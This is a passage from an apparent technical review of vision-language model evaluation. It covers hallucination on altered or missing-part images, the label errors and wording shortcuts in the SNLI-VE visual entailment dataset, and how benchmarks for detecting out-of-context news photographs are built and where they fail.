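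The study tested five models from 2025, but not GPT-4V: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on unaltered pictures, but they averaged 17.05% on altered ones and only 2.12% on altered animals. Three quarters of all answers would have been right for the normal version, so the models weren't just miscounting. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%.

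The models may have had the information they needed. In a separate experiment, a simple classifier that used only the output of image encoders got 95.26% of the leg counts right. This evidence is indirect, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the encoders of the five models, but it suggests that a language prior overrode the information from the encoder.

Removing the background raised the average to 38.14%, perhaps because the models then had fewer cues to the usual answer. Neither asking the models to check their answers nor adding examples of other altered animals to the prompt helped much. Accuracy rose with reasoning length to about 40%, then fell. But models may reason longest on the hardest questions, so the decline doesn't prove that extra reasoning causes mistakes.

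### How much of the gap has closed

Scores on VLMBias rose quickly. ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, a page about the Chinese company's own models with results from April 2026, gives these figures:

| Model | Score on VLMBias |
|---|---|
| Average of five models from 2025 | 17.05% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 80.6% |

The best of these is within the range people reached under time pressure. But VLMBias had been public for almost a year, and developers could have trained their models on similar pictures, so the improvement, though real, may not extend to other kinds of unexpected detail.

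On HallusionBench, ByteDance reported 68% for Seed2.0 Pro in early 2026, and the best model in its comparison reached 69.9%. These scores may not be comparable with GPT-4V's 31.42%, because the benchmark has several metrics and high pair accuracy is much harder to achieve than high accuracy on single questions. A model that gets 68% of single questions right would get about 46% of two-question pairs right if its errors were independent.

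Models have become much better at answering questions about simple shapes. Vo and colleagues cite an accuracy of 58.07% from a 2024 study of BlindTest, which asks about basic arrangements of lines and circles. ByteDance reports 98.6% for Seed2.0 Pro. Progress on MMVP and NaturalBench is harder to judge because ByteDance's April comparison includes neither. Models' abilities also remain uneven. In the same comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.5% on MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions with pictures, but only 54.4% on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills.

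Independent researchers have also built new tests that developers had no time to prepare for. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 pictures by removing one essential part from an object in a real photograph, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle. For each picture and its original, they asked nine models from 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The table covers six of the nine, which they tested in October 2026.

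| Model | Original photographs: correct | Part removed: "clearly visible" | Part removed: "hard to see" | Part removed: "not visible" (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 26.5% | 13.1% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 23.5% | 22.3% | 54.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 33.2% | 16.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 35.6% | 17.5% | 46.9% |
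| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 57.1% | 3.3% | 39.6% |
| People | 100.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 97.6% |

The human score is slightly inflated, because the researchers re-edited any picture in which at least two of the three annotators thought they could still see the part. The models include lighter versions such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the companies' strongest models might do better. Neither point explains a gap of 27 points or more between humans and the models. All nine models failed on 73 of the pictures.

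When the researchers told the models that an object detector had not found the part, every model gave more correct answers. This worked best after the model had given its first answer, but even then between 44% and 85% of the original errors remained.

As with the extra legs, the model may encode the information without using it in its answers. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it distinguished edited from original pictures better than the model's own answers did. They caution that the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the missing part.

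Questions about several pictures at once also remain difficult. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered 69.10% of one set of yes/no questions correctly, but got both questions right in only 45.83% of pairs. As on MMVP and NaturalBench, accuracy on single questions overstated the model's reliability.

### Repeated questions and stated confidence

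Average scores barely change when researchers repeat a test or reword it slightly. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, GPT-4V scored 38.7% on MMVP, 40.3% with the two answer options swapped, and 37.3% with the options labelled with numbers instead of letters. Each change from the original score amounts to two or three pairs out of 150. When Vo and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, average accuracy varied by less than one point.

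Individual answers are less stable than overall scores. Luo and colleagues asked each model the same questions twice, and no model's overall score changed by more than 4 points. But depending on the model, between 5.5% and 22.6% of the pictures got a correct answer in one run and a wrong one in the other, and the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. This inconsistency matters a lot to someone who asks about one photograph, even though it has little effect on a benchmark score. OpenAI had seen the same problem in 2023, when GPT-4V sometimes gave both right and wrong answers to the same question about a medical image.

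A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers to trust. In one example from Han and colleagues, GPT-4V diagnosed pneumonia in a healthy chest X-ray with a confidence of 0.85. After seeing two labelled X-rays, it correctly called the same image normal, with the same confidence. In another example, it described a painting of a skeleton playing a guitar, explained why it was sure about the guitar, and then chose the label "person" with a confidence of 0.95. Han and colleagues found GPT-4V more cautious in some medical cases, where it gave lower scores and recommended further tests. These are single examples, and a proper check would compare confidence with accuracy over many answers.

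The newer models can give wrong answers just as confidently. In the test of missing parts, when the nine models were wrong, they all chose "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see", the option that would have signalled some doubt.

### Declining to answer

Some visual questions can't be answered from the picture, and the right response is to say so. OpenAI dealt with part of this problem by training GPT-4V to refuse certain requests about people. Early versions would answer questions such as what job a woman in a photograph has, often by relying on stereotypes. The released version was meant to refuse when neither the image nor the text supported an answer. It also refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person, but that was a privacy rule, and GPT-4V might have been able to recognise a celebrity it refused to name. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model can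 tell when an image lacks the information needed to answer.

Most of the tests above can't measure this ability, because every question has a definite answer and a model gets no credit for declining to give one. HallusionBench is a partial exception. Guan and colleagues accept "uncertain" as correct when a question about a chart or map comes without the image, but count it as wrong whenever there is an image. A model can therefore do well by expressing doubt only when the image is missing. The question of whether the dog in the beach snapshot belongs to the woman requires it to express doubt when the image is present.

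## Visual entailment: deciding whether a picture supports a sentence

In visual entailment, models have usually done worst on neutral sentences, which the photograph neither supports nor contradicts. Current models do far better than those of 2023, but many neutral labels in the main dataset, SNLI-VE, are wrong, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

### Photographs in place of captions

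Xie and colleagues made SNLI-VE from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of sentence pairs. The reader accepts one sentence in each pair, the premise, as true and judges the other, the hypothesis, against it. SNLI's premises were captions of Flickr30K photographs. The researchers replaced each caption with its photograph and kept the hypotheses and labels. SNLI-VE has 529,527 training pairs, 17,858 validation pairs and 17,901 test pairs, and its three labels are almost equally common.

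The replacement can make a label wrong. Suppose the caption of the beach snapshot was "A woman throws a stick for a dog", and SNLI had these hypotheses for it:

| Hypothesis | Correct verdict from the caption | Correct verdict from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is playing with an animal | Entailed | Entailed |
| The dog belongs to the woman | Neutral | Neutral |
| The woman is asleep | Contradicted | Contradicted |
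| The woman is wearing a yellow raincoat | Neutral | Entailed |
| The dog is white | Neutral | Contradicted |

Entailed labels stay correct, because a photograph that supports the caption also supports whatever follows from the caption. Neutral labels often become wrong, because the photograph shows details that the caption leaves out. A contradicted label can become wrong too, for example if a second woman is asleep in the background. Xie and colleagues knew of this risk but considered it tolerable based on earlier work. Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) report in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* that later research found 39% of the neutral labels in the validation and test sets were wrong.

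A third of the labels are neutral, so a 39% error rate among them means that about 13% of all labels are wrong. A model that judged every photograph correctly would therefore score about 87% on the test set and agree with only 61% of the neutral labels. Yet OFA, a 2022 model fine-tuned on SNLI-VE, scored 91.2%. If the 39% figure is right, OFA must have reproduced some of the wrong labels, presumably because it had learned the same mistakes from the training set.

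A later version, e-SNLI-VE, adds written explanations and hand-corrected validation and test labels. Of its 14,740 test pairs, 38.8% are labelled contradiction, 35.4% entailment and 25.8% neutral. Some labels are still wrong. For example, Pitta and colleagues found "a plane is flying" labelled as entailed by a photograph of a person on a swing.

### Sentences that give away their label

SNLI-VE's other inherited fault is that the wording of a sentence often hints at its label. A model that Xie and colleagues trained on the hypotheses alone scored 67.0% on the test set, though they had expected it to do no better than guessing. Their best model that also used the photographs scored only 71.4%.

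Even the number of claims in a hypothesis is a clue to its label. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) used a language model to split each hypothesis into separate claims. Of the test hypotheses with one claim, 39.2% were entailed and 27.4% neutral. Of those with three, 20.4% were entailed and 51.1% neutral. Answering "entailed" for every single-claim hypothesis and "neutral" for all the others would give the correct label about 41% of the time, without any other information from the text or the photographs.

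A system trained on SNLI-VE should therefore score well above 67% before anyone concludes that it uses the pictures. A zero-shot model hasn't learned these clues from the dataset's labels, so random guessing (33%) is a fairer baseline.

### One similarity score for three verdicts

CLIP gives only a similarity score for each image and sentence, so anyone using it for entailment has to decide which scores correspond to which verdict. For UniFine, which also used CLIP to answer questions, Sun and colleagues calculated the scores of all the validation pairs and used an algorithm to sort them into three clusters. They treated the highest-scoring cluster as entailment, the middle one as neutral and the lowest as contradiction. They then gave each pair the verdict of the cluster whose centre was closest to its score.

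| Accuracy on SNLI-VE | Contradicted | Neutral | Entailed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity alone | 67.6% | 18.7% | 55.9% | 47.4% |
| UniFine, with a larger CLIP, close-ups and generated captions | 68.3% | 29.6% | 52.7% | 50.2% |

Both versions did worse than random guessing on neutral sentences. Some invented cosines for the beach snapshot show why a single score has trouble with them:

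| Sentence | Correct verdict | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A woman throws a stick for a dog on a beach | Entailed | 0.28 |
| A woman throws a ball for a dog on a beach | Contradicted | 0.27 |
| The woman is waiting for her sister | Neutral | 0.19 |

The false sentence gets almost the same score as the true one because only one word is wrong. The neutral sentence scores much lower because it mentions almost nothing visible, so no choice of thresholds can put it between the other two. A low score may mean that the picture contains evidence against the sentence or only that it contains none for it, and these two cases need different labels. CLIP probably did better on contradicted sentences because many of them describe a completely different scene.

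The cluster centres were also close together, and Sun and colleagues warn that the results are sensitive to the centres' positions. The method needs a large set of pairs in which the three verdicts are about equally common, so it can't check a single claim against a single photograph.

### Small classifiers on top of CLIP

Keeping more of CLIP's output than a single cosine helps. Song, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP Models are Few-shot Learners*, combined the premise's embedding a and the hypothesis's embedding b into one long list:

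[a, b, a + b, a − b, a × b]

The researchers calculated the sums, differences and products entry by entry. They trained a small classifier on these lists and left CLIP unchanged. The vector a was the embedding of a caption during training and of a photograph during testing. Three versions of CLIP scored between 64.7% and 66.6% on the test set.

Song and colleagues call this "zero-shot cross-modality transfer", but only the use of photographs as premises was new to the classifier. It had trained on the dataset's labelled sentences, so it could have learned the clues in their wording. Its scores were no higher than the 67.0% that Xie and colleagues got from the sentences alone.

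Song and colleagues masked the photographs to check that they mattered, and accuracy dropped to 35–36%. This shows that the classifier's answers depended on the image embedding, but not how much useful information came from the photographs. A masked image was unlike anything the classifier had trained on, and that alone could have lowered accuracy. Training the same classifier on only the sentences would have been a better test.

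Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *XtremeCLIP*, used the same combined lists with far fewer labelled examples. They averaged the lists for each verdict to get three typical lists, or prototypes. They then adjusted these through training and compared new pairs with them. Accuracy was 55.6% with 2,000 examples and 62.1% with 10,000. Retraining all of CLIP on the same 10,000 examples gave 51.1%.

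Tang and colleagues also report 33.7% for CLIP without further training, which is no better than guessing. Sun and colleagues got 47.4% from the same version of CLIP. The most likely explanation is that the two groups turned its output into verdicts in different ways.

### A language model that asks about the picture

*IdealGPT* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2023) left the final judgement to ChatGPT, which had no access to the image. ChatGPT received the hypothesis and a generated caption, then broke the problem into simpler questions about the image, which a vision-language model answered. ChatGPT then gave a verdict or, if it had too little evidence, explained what was missing and generated more questions, for up to four rounds.

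IdealGPT scored 55.3% on 5,000 pairs from SNLI-VE, compared with 40.3% for LLaVA answering directly. MiniGPT-4, another open model from 2023, scored 35.1% because it answered "entailment" almost every time. BLIP-2 could not do the task in this form.

IdealGPT got 56.7% of the entailed sentences and more than 71% of the contradicted ones right, so its accuracy on neutral sentences was at most about 38%. Its design may be part of the reason. A lack of evidence is grounds for judging a sentence neutral, but IdealGPT responds to it by generating more questions. The vision-language model may then make up an answer about something the photograph doesn't show.

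### Llama 3.2 with whole, cropped and black pictures

Pitta and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 11B Vision, an open model that Meta released in 2024, on the corrected labels of e-SNLI-VE. The model scores 75.2% on VQAv2, but it did badly on entailment without further training. They defined the three verdicts in the prompt and tried all six orders of listing them. Average accuracy was 41.0%, slightly above the 38.8% from always answering "contradiction".

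Llama gave the same answer under all six prompts for only 7,106 pairs, less than half of the test set, although the order of the verdicts should not matter. It answered correctly under at least four of the six prompts for only 33.7% of pairs. The model answered "entailment" 57.1% of the time when entailment was listed first and neutral last, and 82.7% of the time when contradiction was first and entailment last. Pitta and colleagues suggest that the model favours the last option listed.

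They then ran both prompts with randomly cropped photographs and with completely black images:

| Image | Accuracy, neutral listed last | "Neutral" answers | Accuracy, entailment listed last | "Neutral" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 44.5% | 33.4% | 41.3% | 10.8% |
| Randomly cropped | 34.4% | 50.8% | 38.0% | 37.3% |
| Black | 36.0% | 14.7% | 36.9% | 8.8% |

Pitta and colleagues conclude from the small drop in accuracy that Llama makes little use of the pictures. A black image neither supports nor contradicts an ordinary sentence about a scene, so the sensible answer is "neutral". When given black images, Llama instead answered "entailment" for 84% to 90% of the sentences and sometimes described evidence that didn't exist. For the sentence "2 basketball players", it described two people in basketball jerseys.

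The results for cropped photographs were almost the opposite. Llama chose "neutral" more often, which is reasonable when the relevant part of the picture may be missing, but its accuracy fell because the researchers compared its answers with the labels for the whole photographs. When "neutral" was the last option listed, Llama scored lower on cropped photographs than on black images, even though its response to cropping made more sense.

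Adding solved examples to the prompt gave mixed results. With three examples, one per verdict, accuracy reached 48.7% at best, when the contradiction example came first and the prompt also listed contradiction first. With the neutral example first, accuracy was 42–43%. Even in the best case, the model called only 5.2% of pairs neutral, although 25.8% were. With six examples, it instead called 70–80% of pairs neutral, and accuracy fell to 35.0–36.5%. Pitta and colleagues ran each setting once with randomly chosen examples, so other examples might have given different figures.

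Fine-tuning Llama on e-SNLI-VE raised its accuracy to 83.3%, above the previous best of 80.9%, though it remained weakest on the neutral verdict. Llama evidently could learn the task, but it may also have learned clues in the wording. The researchers tested only the model without fine-tuning on black images, so it is unclear how much of the 83.3% depends on the photographs.

The model's explanations don't settle this either. The fine-tuned model's explanations scored 89.2% on BERTScore, which measures how similar they are in meaning to human explanations. The original model scored 86.6–86.9% with real photographs and slightly more, 87.1%, with black images, so a plausible explanation of an imaginary picture can score as well as an explanation of a real one.

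### Newer models and the neutral labels

More recent models do much better without fine-tuning. Vethiappan and colleagues tested seven models on SNLI-VE in 2026, and the best, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 76.5%. Two models with only 8 billion weights, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 74.9% and 74.5%. All three beat the 67% that Xie and colleagues reached by training on the sentences alone.

These results aren't directly comparable with Llama's, because SNLI-VE has the uncorrected labels. Vethiappan and colleagues also chose the best prompt for each model and took its prediction from either its written answer or the probabilities of the three labels, whichever worked better. Those differences probably can't explain a gap of about 30 points. However, the newer models may have seen some of the photographs and labels in training, since both had been public for years.

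The researchers also tried having the 8B models judge each claim in a sentence separately. The whole sentence counted as entailed if the picture supported every claim, contradicted if it contradicted any of them, and neutral otherwise. This rule is logically sound, but it corrected only 468 test verdicts and made 644 correct ones wrong. Splitting a sentence removes context, and a mistake on any one claim can change the final verdict. If a model judges each claim correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every claim in a three-claim sentence right only 73% of the time. Showing the models all the claims together avoided the loss in accuracy.

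Vethiappan and colleagues then combined 12 verdicts per pair, which the two 8B models produced using different prompts and ways of presenting the claims. A majority vote scored 76.9% on the test set. A small classifier trained on labelled examples to combine the verdicts reached 80.3%, mainly because it matched 68.2% of the neutral labels instead of 55.1%.

Probably not all of this gain reflects better judgement. If 39% of the neutral labels are wrong, a perfect judge would agree with only 61% of them. The majority vote was not far below that figure, but the classifier was above it, so it must have matched some wrong labels. The classifier received neither the photograph nor the text, but it did receive the sentence's length and number of claims, which can both help predict the dataset's label. Testing it on the corrected labels of e-SNLI-VE would show how much of the improvement is real.

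High scores on SNLI-VE may also not carry over to other image-sentence pairs. *Revising Image-Text Retrieval via Multi-Modal Entailment* (Yan, Ai and colleagues, 2022) had annotators judge 2,000 pairs of COCO and Flickr30K images with captions that mostly came from other, similar images. OFA scored 73.3% on these pairs, against 91.2% on SNLI-VE, even though the new task was only to decide whether the image entailed the caption. About half of the pairs were entailed, and OFA predicted entailment too often. Yan and colleagues chose most of the captions because a retrieval model ranked them highly for the image, so the test was harder than one with random pairs.

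### Checking a claim against other documents

Fact-checkers rarely have to judge a claim from its picture alone. They can look for reports about the same event and compare both the words and the images. *Factify 2* (2023) treats this as an entailment task. Each item contains a claim with an image and a document with an image, along with any text that software could read from the images. A model has to choose one of five labels:

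| Label | Document's text | The two images |
|---|---|---|
| Support, multimodal | Supports the claim | Similar |
| Support, text | Supports the claim | Not similar |
| Insufficient, multimodal | Neither supports nor refutes it | Similar |
| Insufficient, text | Neither supports nor refutes it | Not similar |
| Refute | Contradicts the claim | Also contradict each other |

The definition of "refute" isn't entirely consistent. *Factify 2* requires both the text and the image to contradict the claim, while *Team Yao at Factify 2022* (2022), which describes an entry in the first Factify competition, says the "images and/or text" contradict it.

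For the other four labels, the image comparison only measures whether the two pictures are similar, not whether a picture supports the claim. Suppose someone posts the old beach snapshot with a claim about Tuesday's oil spill, and a search finds the original post, which describes an ordinary walk. The images match, but the post's text doesn't mention a spill, so the correct label is "insufficient, multimodal". A person would notice that the original post is years old and conclude that the snapshot can't show Tuesday's beach, but the label doesn't express that conclusion.

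Factify results are weak evidence of how well models handle new claims. *MultiCheck* (2025) describes Factify 2 as having 50,000 claims from verified news accounts on Twitter and from fact-checking sites. The original test labels were not public, so *MultiCheck* tested on the validation set, which came from the same collection as the training claims. If the true claims come mostly from news accounts and the false ones from fact-checking sites, a model could score well by recognising the style of each source.

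False claims are harder to collect than true ones. *FACTIFY3M* (2023) describes a later dataset with five entailment classes and adds adversarial stories to the "refute" class. A model that learns to reject such stories may still miss false claims that people write.

Preparing a dataset for testing can also introduce new clues to the answers. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) uses Fin-Fact, a fact-checking dataset in which many "claims" were only fragments, such as "Google PhoneBook". The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the evidence and the correct label and had it rewrite these fragments as full sentences. The new wording may therefore hint at the answer, much as the wording does in SNLI-VE.

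They also used the dataset's own evidence, 39,850 sentences and 3,027 images, to build the collection of documents that models search, so relevant evidence is probably available for every claim. Someone checking a claim about this morning's news may find no relevant document, and then even a perfect entailment model could only answer "insufficient".

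## Real photographs with false captions

An out-of-context image is an unaltered photograph presented with a false caption or as evidence of the wrong event. The survey *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (2023) counts using such images among the most common and easiest ways to create visual misinformation, since it takes only an old photograph and a sentence.

Some detectors reach 90% accuracy on news photographs that a program has paired with the wrong captions. When the caption belongs with the photograph but gives a false date, place or name, the same detectors are about as accurate as guessing. In one test, a web search raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 points, mainly by helping it confirm true posts.

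### A bridge that collapsed before the war

A photograph of a railway bridge that had collapsed into water circulated with the claim that the collapse happened in 2022, during the war between Russia and Ukraine. Reuters reported that it had happened in June 2020 in Murmansk, Russia.

Suppose a model that never makes mistakes gets this photograph in each of the three tasks:

| Task | Text given to the model | Correct output |
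|---|---|---|
| Image-text matching | "A railway bridge destroyed in 2022 during the Russia-Ukraine war" | A high score, because the picture shows a wrecked railway bridge |
| Visual question answering | "What has happened to the bridge?" | "It has collapsed into the water" |
| Visual entailment | "The bridge collapsed in 2022" | Undecided |

As with the beach snapshot and the oil spill, all three outputs are right, but none reveals that the caption gives the wrong date, place and cause. Some photographs contain clues to these, such as a shop sign or a landmark, and a better model will detect more of them. But a photograph of a wrecked railway bridge may contain little to show whether it was taken in 2020 or 2022.

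A model can then only guess the date, unless it was trained on this photograph with its real date or can search the web for an earlier copy.

### News photographs that a program mismatched

Training a detector takes thousands of examples, more than fact-checkers have published. In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) generated examples automatically, using captioned photographs from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post.

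Pairing captions with random photographs would have been too easy to detect. When CLIP had to pick the right news photograph for a caption out of five, it succeeded 97.39% of the time. The researchers therefore searched for convincing wrong photographs, using four rules:

- The photograph is the one that CLIP rates as most similar to the caption.
- The photograph's own caption is the most similar to the given caption.
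- The photograph shows a person named in the caption, but in a different context.
- The photograph shows the same kind of scene at a different event.

For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, the photo matched under the first rule showed a flood in New York, and the one matched under the last rule showed a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile. The two stories had to be at least 30 days apart. Except under the rule about people, their captions couldn't share any names, which reduced the risk of accidentally pairing a photo with a true caption.

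Each caption appears twice, once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so a model that reads only the captions can't beat 50% accuracy. The researchers also filtered the pairs until CLIP scored the wrong photograph at least as high as the right one in half the cases. Without further training, CLIP therefore chooses the right photograph exactly 50% of the time, but this figure results from the filter and doesn't measure CLIP's ability.

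The table shows accuracy on a test set that mixes the four rules equally. For people, it covers a sample of 200 pairs.

| Judge | All pairs | Genuine pairs | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on the photographs alone | 52.9% | – | – |
| CLIP, trained on the mixed set | 60.2% | 70.1% | 50.4% |
| CLIP, trained on the whole collection | 66.1% | 75.7% | 56.5% |
| People | 65.6% | 96.2% | 35.0% |

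People accepted almost two thirds of the mismatched pairs, which supports Luo and colleagues' warning that a program can now pick convincing photographs for false stories. The researchers used CLIP to pick the photographs, and someone trying to deceive people could do the same.

The comparison with people makes CLIP look better than it should, because the researchers told the crowd workers not to use a search engine, which is where a professional fact-checker would start. Workers were right 58.9% of the time when they said a search would help and 76.0% of the time when they said it wouldn't. All five workers missed 31 of the 100 mismatched pairs. The researchers estimate that someone who recognised the people or knew more of the context could have solved about two thirds of those.

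### Fact-checked cases with fewer shortcuts

*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) found that on two older test sets, models given only the image or only the text outscored similar models given both. On a collection of tweets, an image-only model scored 83.7%, while a similar model that was also given the text scored 79.7%. On COSMOS, a set of captioned news pictures, a text-only model scored 72.6%, while its counterpart given both scored 61.8%.

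Many false claims come with a picture that has little bearing on them. In one COSMOS example, the picture is only loosely related to the claim, which is about dead people turning up to vote. A detector can judge such a claim from the text alone, so a high score doesn't show that it compared the claim with the picture.

VERITE, the replacement, excludes such cases. It is based on 338 fact-checking articles, 260 from Snopes and 78 from Reuters, published between 2001 and January 2023. The researchers made up to three pairs from each article, as they did with the bridge:

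| Kind of pair | Number | Photograph | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 338 | The bridge in Murmansk | It collapsed in June 2020 in Murmansk |
| Miscaptioned | 338 | The bridge in Murmansk | It collapsed in 2022 during the war |
| Swapped photograph | 324 | A collapsed railway bridge in Chile | It collapsed in June 2020 in Murmansk |

Only the miscaptioned pairs come from false claims that fact-checkers had investigated. The researchers used Google's image search to find the swapped photographs. They removed words such as "allegedly" from the captions and gave true and false captions the same sentence structure, so that a model couldn't tell them apart by style.

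Every photograph from an article appears with both a true and a false caption, and nearly every true caption appears with both a right and a wrong photograph. Like VQAv2's paired pictures, this design is meant to penalise a model that ignores one of its two inputs.

The balance is incomplete because each false caption appears only once. A text-only model that recognised every false caption and called everything else true would correctly label 338 miscaptioned and 338 true pairs, or 67.6% of the total. The best text-only model scored only 43.7%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three kinds.

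The best detector given both photograph and caption scored 52.1%. It combined CLIP's embeddings in a small network trained on large sets of machine-generated examples. It recognised 70.7% of the true pairs and 52.2% of the swapped photographs, but only 33.4% of the miscaptioned ones, about the same as guessing.

### Six similarity scores against elaborate detectors

Later detectors also used evidence from the web, and their scores on NewsCLIPpings rose to about 90%. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this success required checking facts.

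MUSE, a simple detector, uses CLIP to embed the photograph, the caption, the most similar image found by searching for the caption, and the most similar text found by searching for the photograph. It then computes the cosine similarity between each pair of embeddings, which gives six numbers. A small trained classifier uses only these numbers to decide whether the original pair is genuine, with no access to the date or the names in the caption.

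The table compares MUSE with RED-DOT, an earlier and more elaborate detector, and with AITR, a larger network that the researchers built around the same six numbers. Random guessing would score about 50% in every row.

| Test | RED-DOT | MUSE | AITR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings | 90.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| VERITE, true or swapped photograph | 76.9% | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| VERITE, true or miscaptioned | – | 51.2% | 51.8% |

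On NewsCLIPpings, MUSE also beat SNIFFER, which fine-tunes a large vision-language model for the task and scored 88.4%. A version of MUSE trained on only 710 pairs still did well, which suggests the pattern it had to learn was very simple.

MUSE reached 80.7% accuracy on NewsCLIPpings without any search, using only the cosine similarity between photograph and caption. Luo and colleagues had filtered the pairs to make this similarity useless, and none of the CLIP models they trained reached 68%. MUSE probably did better because it used a larger CLIP model than the one used for filtering, and the larger model could distinguish many of the same pairs.

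The search results help because genuine pairs in NewsCLIPpings come from four major news outlets, so a search often returns the original article with the same photograph. The median cosine similarity between the photograph and the best image found was 0.91 for genuine pairs and 0.69 for mismatched ones. MUSE has therefore learned to recognise pairs already published together, which has little to do with whether the caption is true. A true caption on an unpublished holiday photograph might be classified as a mismatch.

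Miscaptioned photographs defeat this method, as the median cosines on VERITE show:

| Items compared | True pairs | Miscaptioned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and caption | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Photograph and image found | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Caption and text found | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The first two rows barely differ, because both kinds of pair contain the same photographs and captions about the same visible scene. In the last row, false captions resemble the text found on the web more than true ones do, which is the opposite of what a detector needs. Searching for a well-known misused photograph probably brings up pages that repeat the false claim, including articles that debunk it. A person who read such an article would learn that the caption is false, but cosine similarity measures only how similar the words are. MUSE recognised just 12.4% of the miscaptioned pairs.

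A score of 90% on NewsCLIPpings is thus good evidence that a detector can spot a photograph from the wrong news story, but very weak evidence that it can check a caption. Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend also testing detectors on fact-checked cases and training them on captions with altered names, dates and places.

Newer papers describe similar problems. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali and English captions, reports that text alone often gives a strong signal, largely because of how the benchmark was built. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a paper on detecting rumours, warns against counting how many web pages match a claim, since several may copy a single source.

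### GPT-4V and BLIP-2 without special training

The detectors above learned from thousands of labelled pairs. In *MMFakeBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) instead tested 15 large vision-language models zero-shot on 11,000 image-text pairs. The models had to classify each pair as real (30%), having a false text (30%), having a false image (10%) or combining an image and a text that didn't belong together (30%). Most kinds of mismatch came from NewsCLIPpings or edited COCO captions and pictures.

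The main score was F1, which for each category combines precision (the share of the model's answers in that category that are right) and recall (the share of the category that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers averaged F1 over the four categories. A model that always answers "real" has a precision of 30% and a recall of 100% for that category, which gives an F1 of 46%. Its F1 is zero for the other three categories, so its average is 11.5%.

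| Model | Average F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "real" | 11.5% | 30.0% |
| BLIP-2, largest version tested | 16.3% | 32.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion weights | 25.4% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4V | 48.8% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4V, prompted to check in stages | 61.5% | 61.0% |

BLIP-2 did barely better than a model that always gives the same answer. People scored 37.9% accuracy on a smaller set, lower than GPT-4V, but they had to identify the kind of falsehood as well as notice it, so their score is a poor estimate of how often people are fooled.

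The table can't show whether GPT-4V succeeded because it perceived the images better, followed the instructions better or had memorised the stories. The news photographs and many of the rumours were older than the model, so its training data may have included some of them alongside the correct facts.

In an experiment with LLaVA, researchers split the task into three questions: is the text true, is the image genuine, and do the two fit together? They also had the model reason about each question and look up facts in Wikipedia.

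| LLaVA-1.6, F1 on 1,000 pairs | False text | Mismatched pair | All four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary prompt | 5.8% | 38.6% | 25.7% |
| Three separate questions | 16.5% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
| Questions and reasoning, without Wikipedia | 18.0% | 46.3% | 43.8% |
| Questions, reasoning and Wikipedia | 37.6% | 49.2% | 49.9% |

About three quarters of the total gain came without outside evidence, using the same model and the same pictures. This suggests that a model can do better than its results with an ordinary prompt indicate. Adding evidence from Wikipedia doubled the score on false texts but added only 3 points on mismatched pairs. An encyclopedia can provide facts that refute a false statement about the world, but it rarely records where a particular news photograph was taken.

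### What a web search adds

To test whether a model relies on evidence rather than memory, researchers need events that it can't remember. For *XFacta*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 2,400 posts with images from X (formerly Twitter), dated from January 2024 to April 2025 and all newer than GPT-4o's training data. The 1,200 true posts came from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC. Journalists or X's Community Notes, where users add corrections, had flagged the 1,200 false ones. Some of the false posts used out-of-context photographs, and others had misleading text or manipulated images.

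The researchers compared different kinds of evidence on 240 of the posts, half of them true. They excluded web pages from the sites they had used to build the dataset, so that a search couldn't simply return the label. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Evidence given to the model | GPT-4o, all | True posts | False posts | Gemini 2.0 Flash, all | True posts | False posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
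| None | 70.8 | 50.8 | 90.8 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 65.0 |
| Text found by searching for the post's words | 87.1 | 97.5 | 76.7 | 81.3 | 98.3 | 64.2 |
| Images found by searching for the post's words | 81.7 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 77.9 | 90.8 | 65.0 |
| Text found by searching for the image | 77.9 | 70.0 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 74.1 |

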